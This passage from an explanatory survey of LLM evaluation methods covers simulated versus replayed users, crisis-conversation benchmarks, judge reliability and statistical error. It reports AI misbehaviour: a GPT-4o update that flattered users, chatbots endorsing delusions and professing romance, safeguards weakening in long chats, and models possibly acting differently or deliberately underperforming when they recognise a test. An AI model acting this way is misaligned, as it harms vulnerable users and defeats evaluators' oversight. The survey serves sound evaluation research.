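This doesn't contradict SimulatorArena, because the two studies gave the simulators different kinds of detail. Dou and colleagues described how a real person had behaved, including how little that person wrote. Liu and colleagues supplied an invented life story, and the simulators talked about it. An evaluator who adds a biography without limiting how much of it the simulator reveals can expect the simulated user to overshare.

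The simulated users also praised the assistant much more than real users did. UserLM came closest to the real conversations on most measures, with a distance of 6.7 on feedback, compared with 25 to 45 for the others. Its training data included one of the two collections, which gave it an advantage. But in the customer-service tasks it was among the least realistic simulators, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A simulator that resembles people in one kind of conversation therefore needs to be checked again before it is used in another.

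### Replaying real conversations

An evaluator who has records of real conversations can replay them instead of simulating a user. The tested model gets a conversation up to and including one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. The evaluator scores that reply and discards it. For the next test, the model gets the original conversation, with the original chatbot's replies, up to and including the user's following message. Every model is therefore tested on single replies to the same real histories.

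Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used this method in *DelusionEval* with the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. They selected 589 stretches of conversation, usually about 20 messages long, that showed at least one of 16 behaviours. Most of these behaviours were potentially harmful, such as endorsing a delusion or professing romantic feelings, but two, discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence, were desirable. GPT-5.1 judged the new replies. Its judgements matched those of human annotators 77.9% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.57, so small differences between models may not be real.

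The results included the following shares of replies, where a high number is good only in the last column:

| Replies from | Delusional | Relationship-building | Facilitates harm | Discourages harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, replayed | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% | – |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | under 1% | 63.2% |

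Newer models sometimes did worse than older ones. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship-building behaviour in 27.0% of replies, about twice the rate of the smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.6%).

GPT-4o wrote about 64% of the original replies, yet it did much better when Moore and colleagues reran it on the same conversations. They expected this, because they had chosen the conversations for their bad replies. If a model endorses a delusion half the time and researchers keep mostly the cases where it did, a second attempt will look better even if the model hasn't changed. The replay also lacked the original system prompt and any memory of earlier chats, which may have made the original replies worse. Replaying randomly chosen stretches of conversation would help separate these explanations. Until then, the replayed GPT-4o is a fairer baseline for judging GPT-5.4 than the original transcripts.

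Moore and colleagues also gave the models more of the earlier conversation. With 350 extra messages, the models failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. GPT-5.4 gave more delusional replies and tried to discourage violence less often when the history was longer. The trend remained after the researchers controlled for how often the original chatbot had already behaved badly. This is better evidence about the effect of length than most simulations provide, because the user's final message is real and stays the same however much history precedes it.

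The main weakness of a replay is that the recorded user was answering a different model. Suppose that $f(h)$ is the chance that the new model replies badly after history $h$. The replay and actual use average this chance over different histories:

$$R_{\text{replay}} = \sum_h P_{\text{old}}(h)\,f(h), \qquad R_{\text{use}} = \sum_h P_{\text{new}}(h)\,f(h)$$

$P_{\text{old}}$ is how often a history arises with the original chatbot, and $P_{\text{new}}$ is how often it arises with the new one. A replay measures how well a model handles a conversation that has already gone wrong, but not how often the model's own replies would lead to one. Suppose the new model replies badly 40% of the time once a conversation has become delusional and 2% of the time otherwise. A replay made up of delusional conversations gives a bad-reply rate of 40%. If the new model's calmer replies mean that only a tenth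 of such users' histories become delusional, the rate in use is $0.1 \times 40\% + 0.9 \times 2\% = 5.8\%$. A model that drew more users into delusions could do worse in use than in a replay of mixed conversations.

### Patients' follow-up questions

In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) took patients' questions and follow-ups from a Reddit forum where verified health professionals answer them. They tested five models on 948 questions from 238 conversations, giving each model the real users' messages and its own earlier replies. GPT-4o compared each reply with the physician's and scored it 100 if correct, 50 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. In a second version, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with the physician's.

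| Model | First reply | Third reply | Third reply, after physician's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

All five models did worse by the third reply. If their own mistakes had caused most of the decline, the physician's replies should have restored their performance. Those replies helped Haiku only slightly, and GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama did worse with them. Munnangi and Savage conclude that the follow-up questions are harder than the opening ones.

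The comparison makes it unlikely that the models' earlier errors are the main cause. However, the researchers count everything else that lowers the later scores as question difficulty, including any trouble the models have finding details in earlier messages. To separate that trouble from question difficulty, they could rewrite each follow-up as a complete question in a single message, much as Laban and Hayashi did with their joined instructions.

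The scoring may also favour the first reply. Some follow-ups are comments such as "That makes sense". The physician may respond with an unrequested warning, which a model must also give to get full marks. Physicians' replies averaged only 62 words, and seeing them may have led the models to write shorter replies that left out points the judge required. Patients also wrote their follow-ups in response to the physician, so these may not fit the model's own replies. Munnangi and Savage leave a comparison of the judge's scores with physicians' ratings to future work.

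They also report that GPT-5 gave a wrong reply 38.6% of the time after another wrong reply, but 6.3% after a correct one. They describe this as errors spreading through the conversation, but the likelier explanation is that some conversations are harder than others. A conversation about an obscure illness is likely to produce several wrong replies even if none affects the next. GPT-5 also did no better with the physician's replies, which would have stopped errors from spreading.

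### What OpenAI's tests missed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the results of automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

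OpenAI had already tried the update on real users, so more realistic users would not have solved this problem. The trial recorded whether people liked the replies, and people often like agreement. OpenAI thinks the same kind of feedback helped cause the problem, since the update's training had begun to reward replies that users gave a thumbs-up. In its first statement, which the blogger Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Researchers already had tests in which the user holds a wrong opinion, and one of these might have caught the fault. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good.

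Four months later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly refer a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. A model with this problem would still pass a test that scores only the first reply.

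According to The Decoder, OpenAI has since said that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then reported that further changes had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. ChatGPT can now also keep short notes about serious safety concerns for use in later conversations.

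These figures are hard to interpret. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, so a 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. A model that was already 95% reliable couldn't improve by 50% on the same test, so the later tests must have been harder or different. The tests are also OpenAI's own, built from conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations. An outside team could check the claim by replaying real histories of different lengths, as Moore and colleagues did with the earlier GPT-5.4.

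Longer tasks raise a similar problem. In July 2026, OpenAI reported unwanted behaviour that its pre-release tests had missed. It found the behaviour while monitoring the use of an internal model built to work alone for long periods.

### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

A realistic user also matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as Anthropic suspected of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The differences between simulated and real users give a model something to go on, and the evidence adds up over a conversation. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 99% of GPT-4o's messages were not short, compared with 71% of people's. If messages were independent, a run of $n$ messages with no short one would favour a simulated user over a real one by a factor of

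$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.71}\right)^n$$

which is about 5 after five messages and 28 after ten. The true factor is smaller, because a person who writes long messages tends to keep doing so. But a model could combine this cue with others, such as unusual politeness and a complete set of details in the first message.

Dou and colleagues tested something close to this by showing GPT-4o a real and a simulated conversation and asking which had the real user. Detailed user profiles made the two harder to tell apart. But GPT-4o compared two finished conversations, while a model under test sees only one and isn't told that the user may be simulated.

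Moore and colleagues replaced names in real conversations with fictional full names, some with professional titles, to protect users' privacy. They warn that these names could look out of place in a casual chat and suggest that the conversation is a test.

The clues that reveal a test probably differ between formats. A multiple-choice question looks like an exam, and an evaluator can do little to hide that. This may matter little on a test of knowledge, since recognising the exam doesn't supply the answer, although a model could still deliberately score below its ability. On a test of bias or sycophancy, a model could choose the answer it expects the evaluator to want. In a chat, the user's manner is the main clue. In a longer task with software tools, the evaluator may also have to invent files, emails and search results, any of which could be inconsistent or implausible. This suggests that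 long simulated tasks are harder to disguise than short chats, but none of these comparisons between simulated and real users measured how often a model recognised the test.

To measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real use, an evaluator could collect examples of both in each format, ask the model how likely each example is to be a test, and compute a separate AUROC for multiple-choice questions, chats and long tasks. A high AUROC would show that the model can distinguish them when asked, but not whether it does so unprompted or acts differently as a result. To check whether it acts differently, the evaluator would need to give the model the same task with and without the details that suggest a test, then compare its behavior.

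## What each method costs and how repeatable its results are

Running every task twice, with and without the details that suggest a test, doubles the number of calls to the model. This hardly matters when each reply is a single letter, but matters more for long conversations, which cost more to run and give less precise results than one would expect from the number of replies.

### Calls and text

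A multiple-choice question takes one call to the model, and asking for its confidence separately takes one more. Measuring agreement among 20 sampled answers takes 20 calls, plus any needed to decide which answers mean the same thing. A dialogue can take three calls per turn: one for the simulated user's message, one for the tested model's reply and one for a judge to score the reply. Laban and Hayashi needed up to four calls per turn, since one model classified each reply and another picked out the answer before scoring. Writing the user's messages in advance saves one call per turn.

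The calls in a dialogue also get longer, because the model has to read the whole conversation again before each reply. If every turn adds $k$ tokens, the model reads

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} kt = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens over $n$ turns. At 500 tokens per turn, ten turns take 27,500 input tokens, compared with 500 for one turn and 5,000 for ten separate questions. A simulated user and a judge that also read everything at every turn roughly triple the total. Caching, in which the provider stores the processed history and charges less for rereading it, makes this cheaper. If repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, the tested model's ten turns would cost as much as 7,250 ordinary tokens. Repeated runs then multiply whatever is left.

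In May 2025, Laban and Hayashi put the cost of their 200,000 or more simulated conversations at about $5,000, or at most 2.5 cents each. That count includes the versions with the whole task in one message, so the multi-turn conversations probably cost more than the average. Dou and colleagues published separate costs per conversation in October 2025:

| User | Maths tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
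| Simulated, simplest prompt | $0.02 | $0.05 |
| Simulated, with the best profile | $0.09 | $0.10 |
| Person | $5.33 | $6.50 |

The human cost figures are probably too low. The researchers paid $20 an hour and spent about $10,000 on 909 conversations, or about $11 each. At the prices in the table, the same conversations would have cost about $5,400. The difference may have gone to fees, trials or discarded work.

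Conversations with a simulator aren't always a better buy than conversations with people, even at 10 cents against $11. Running more of them reduces chance error but doesn't make the simulator more like a person. In the customer-service tests of Zhou and colleagues, using more simulated customers would only have given a more precise estimate of an inflated success rate.

### How precise is a score?

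Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from all the questions an evaluator could have asked. If a model gets a share $\bar{s}$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. A score of 85% is accurate to about 2.2 points with 1,000 questions and 7 points with 100.

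*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using this kind of interval, which relies on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In one of its examples, a model that answers all 20 questions on a tool-use test correctly has a standard error of zero, which implies that its score is certain. But a model that is right 86% of the time would also get a perfect score in about 5% of runs. Multi-turn evaluations often use sets of conversations this small.

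Measuring calibration takes more questions than measuring accuracy. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on ten answers, and its answers at that confidence are right 70% of the time in the long run. The share it gets right among those ten will still differ from 70% by about 11 percentage points on average, and the expected calibration error includes that difference as if it were miscalibration. With 100 answers at that confidence, the average difference is under 4 points.

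Another source of error is the randomness in the model's output. According to *evalci* (2026), two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Running each question $K$ times and averaging reduces this part of the error:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the model's chance of getting a question right, which varies between questions, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs on one question. In Miller's example, the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so $\text{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and the average $\sigma^2$ is 1/6. Running each question twice then reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. Ten runs reduce it by 60%, and further runs can never reduce it by more than two thirds. Using ten times as many questions would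 cost about the same as ten runs and reduce the variance by 90%. Repeated runs are therefore a poor way to make an average more precise, but they are the only way to measure how much replies to the same question vary.

A multiple-choice test can avoid this error if the model answers without first writing out its reasoning. The evaluator scores each question by the probability the model assigns to the right letter, which gives the full two-thirds reduction in variance from a single call. Setting the model's randomness (its temperature) to zero does not have the same effect. In a true/false version of the same example, the model would always get a question right if its chance had been above 50% and always get it wrong if its chance had been below 50%. The variance between questions would triple to 1/4, equal to the total variance of a single ordinary run, and repeated runs could no longer reduce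 it.

When comparing two models, an evaluator should give both the same questions and analyse the difference in their scores on each one. In another of Miller's examples, where the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a third. This method doesn't make it safe to average unrelated tests, which was the problem with the composite safety score that Gringras examined.

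### A thousand turns are not a thousand tests

The formula for the standard error assumes independent questions, but turns from one conversation share a topic, a user and a history. Suppose each turn's score has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two turns in a conversation have correlation $\rho$. The total score over $m$ turns has variance $m\sigma^2[1+(m-1)\rho]$, where independent turns would have $m\sigma^2$. So $n$ turns carry as much information as

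$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 1,000 turns in conversations of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, that is $1000/5.5$, or about 182. A score of 85% is then accurate to about 5.2 points, not 2.2.

A conversation of any length gives at most as much information as $1/\rho$ independent turns, which is two in this example. Two hundred conversations of five turns also contain 1,000 turns, but give as much information as 333 independent ones. They also cost less, because the tested model reads 1.5 million tokens instead of 2.75 million. But short conversations cannot reveal failures that appear only late in a conversation.

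In practice, conversations differ in length and in how closely their turns agree. Miller therefore estimates the clustered standard error directly from the scores. With many items, it is almost exactly

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i-\bar{s})\Bigr)^2}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on item $i$ and $c$ runs over the clusters. Adding up the deviations within each cluster before squaring makes the error larger when the scores in a cluster rise and fall together. A cluster can be a conversation, a passage with several questions about it, or repeated runs of one question.

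In Miller's tests with Anthropic models, the clustered standard error on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, was 3.05 times the ordinary one. If every passage had the same number of questions, that would imply a correlation of about 0.54 between questions on the same passage, so 0.5 is a realistic value for related questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10, so evaluators have to measure the correlation for each test.

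### Crisis conversations scored by checklist

Scoring conversations reliably takes a lot of work. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026) tested 25 models on 718 tasks about suicide and self-harm, with user messages written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. The user sends one message in 299 of the tasks and almost always three in the other 419. The tested model writes every reply, but three LLM judges check only the last one against a list of criteria for that task, such as naming a suitable crisis service. The score is the weighted share of criteria that at least two judges mark as met. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 0.884, and the median score was 0.714.

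The models averaged 0.742 on single-turn tasks and 0.685 on multi-turn ones. Unlike the comparison by Laban and Hayashi, this one used different tasks for the two formats, so the multi-turn tasks may be harder or have more demanding criteria. Scoring only the last reply may also contribute to the lower multi-turn average. Giving credit for earlier replies changed 193 of 1,500 multi-turn judgements from missed to met and nine from met to missed. That net gain of 12 percentage points is about twice the gap between the formats, although it ignores the weights and covers only four models.

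To find the turn at which replies got worse, Rein and colleagues also asked three clinicians to rate 492 individual replies as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and to say whether they would send each one. The clinicians' agreement was close to chance, with a kappa of about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for sending. The same clinicians had a kappa of 0.64 on the criteria for the final replies. The researchers therefore withdrew the turn-by-turn analysis.

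Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that raters would reach by chance if each kept the same overall proportion of labels:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two clinicians agree on 82% of replies. If each marks half the replies as safe, chance would produce agreement on 50%, and kappa is $0.32/0.50 = 0.64$. If each marks 90% as safe, chance would produce $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$, and kappa is 0. The raters agree equally often in both cases. (With three raters, researchers use an extension called Fleiss's kappa.)

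The same thing happens in the clinicians' verdicts on the final replies:

| What the criterion requires | Share met | Clinicians agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable sources of help | 64% | 89.5% | 0.77 |
| Steps that reduce the distress | 45% | 80.9% | 0.61 |
| Recognition of the distress | 75% | 75.1% | 0.33 |
| A statement that the chatbot is no clinician | 5% | 92.8% | 0.27 |
| No moralising | 90% | 85.9% | 0.21 |

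Kappa is low in the last two rows mainly because nearly all the verdicts were the same. In the third row, the clinicians actually disagreed more often. Rein and colleagues trace this to instructions that left unclear whether a reply has to name the crisis or only act on it.

The near-zero kappa for single turns could therefore mean that the clinicians had different standards, or that they rated almost everything as safe. The raw agreement would help show which, but the researchers don't give it in their account of the failure. We also can't conclude that early replies are harder to judge than final ones, because the clinicians gave an overall rating in one case and answered specific yes-or-no questions in the other. Withdrawing the analysis was still the right decision. Other studies that report when a model first fails also need to check whether experts agree on single turns, because an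 LLM judge can label every turn confidently even where experts would disagree.

### How far to trust the judges

Rein and colleagues chose their judges for the final replies by comparing all 455 possible three-model panels from a pool of 15 models against the clinicians' labels. The chosen panel had an average kappa of 0.73 with each clinician. This check covered only 75 tasks, but three clinicians each had to give 2,908 verdicts. At half a minute per verdict, that would take them about 73 hours in total.

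A second panel of entirely different judges ranked the 25 models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996) but scored them 0.045 lower on average. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the scores, but it doesn't reliably separate many neighbouring models, since only 11 of the 24 gaps between them were statistically significant.

Models from Meta took the top three places, and the most lenient judge was also a Meta model. To check for favouritism, the researchers removed that judge, which lowered every model's score because the two remaining judges then had to agree. The leader lost 0.069, while models from companies with no judge on the panel lost 0.076, so the Meta judge had not favoured the leader. Reply length is a more serious problem. Longer replies to the same task tended to score higher, and adjusting for length moved the leader from first place to seventh. This adjustment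 may be too harsh, since adding a crisis line or a safety plan also makes a reply longer.

Each model ran three times on every task, and no model's average changed by more than 0.013 between runs. But no model repeated its final reply word for word on more than about 10% of tasks, even though most ran at a temperature of zero. An average over 718 tasks can be stable even when single conversations vary widely, as they did in the repeated runs of Laban and Hayashi.

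### Multiple choice against judged answers

Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *PRISMM-Bench*, compared judged answers with multiple choice on the same kind of question. Their benchmark contains 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers had found in scientific papers, such as a figure that contradicts the text. In the multiple-choice version, a model picks the inconsistency from four options. For the comparison, eight models described it in their own words, on what appear to be about 50 items, and three of them also served as judges. The judges rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the known inconsistency. With the relevant part of the paper in view, they gave these average ratings and ranks:

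| Model that answered | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge: GPT-5 | Judge: GLM 4.5V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.06 (1st) | 2.80 (2nd) | 3.50 (1st) |
| GPT-5 | 2.70 (2nd) | 2.94 (1st) | 3.32 (2nd) |
| Qwen2.5 VL 72B | 2.40 (3rd) | 2.13 (3rd) | 2.60 (6th) |
| GLM 4.5V | 2.08 (5th) | 1.94 (5th) | 2.83 (4th) |

Selch and colleagues conclude that judges clearly favour their own model families. Gemini and GPT-5 each ranked themselves first in that study, but the rest of its evidence is weaker. When the judges didn't see the paper, Gemini ranked GPT-5 first. GLM rated its own answers much higher than the other judges did, but it rated every model generously and still ranked itself only fourth or fifth. Dou and colleagues found no self-preference in any of the five models they considered as raters. Some judges may well favour their own family, but an evaluator can't assume that all do.

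Two judges ranked Qwen third and the other ranked it sixth, so its rank depends on the choice of judge. With about 50 answers per model, chance could also reorder models with similar ratings. Because GPT-5 doesn't allow a temperature of zero, it may rate the same answer differently on a second attempt.

Multiple choice avoids all of these scoring errors, but the first version of the test had a worse fault. The length and phrasing of the options gave away the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right option 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper, when guessing would give 25%. Eight researchers who tried a sample of the questions, also without the paper, got only 27.5%. When Selch and colleagues rewrote the options in a uniform data format, Gemini's score fell to 34.0%. The original version's scores would have been repeatable, but they would partly have measured how well a model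 could spot the odd option out.

Good multiple-choice questions also take a lot of work. A language model found 6,056 possible inconsistencies in 18,009 peer reviews. Annotators checked these against the papers, kept 384, and then refined the wrong options by hand. By comparison, Laban and Hayashi needed only one to four hours to check each set of 90 to 120 split instructions, because they reused tasks that already had answers and scoring programs. The work a test takes therefore depends largely on whether the evaluator can start from an existing one.

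### The methods compared

| Method | Calls per item | Scoring error | Variation between runs | Effort to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1 | Almost none once the program finds the letter reliably | Almost none with token probabilities; otherwise falls with repeats | High for new questions with good wrong options; low when reusing a test |
| Stated confidence | 1 more | Unreadable replies | Varies by model; changing the format of the request can matter more | Low if the questions have an answer key |
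| Agreement among 20 samples | 20 | Mistakes in grouping answers by meaning | About 9 points for an answer the model gives 80% of the time | Low; needs no answer key to compute |
| Dialogue with fixed user messages | 1 per turn, plus judging | Judges' leniency and preference for long replies | Large for one conversation, small for an average over hundreds | High when experts write the messages and criteria |
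| Dialogue with a simulated user | 3 or more per turn | Errors by the judge and the simulated user | Large for one conversation, since the user's messages change too | Moderate when reusing tasks, plus checks of the simulator against people |
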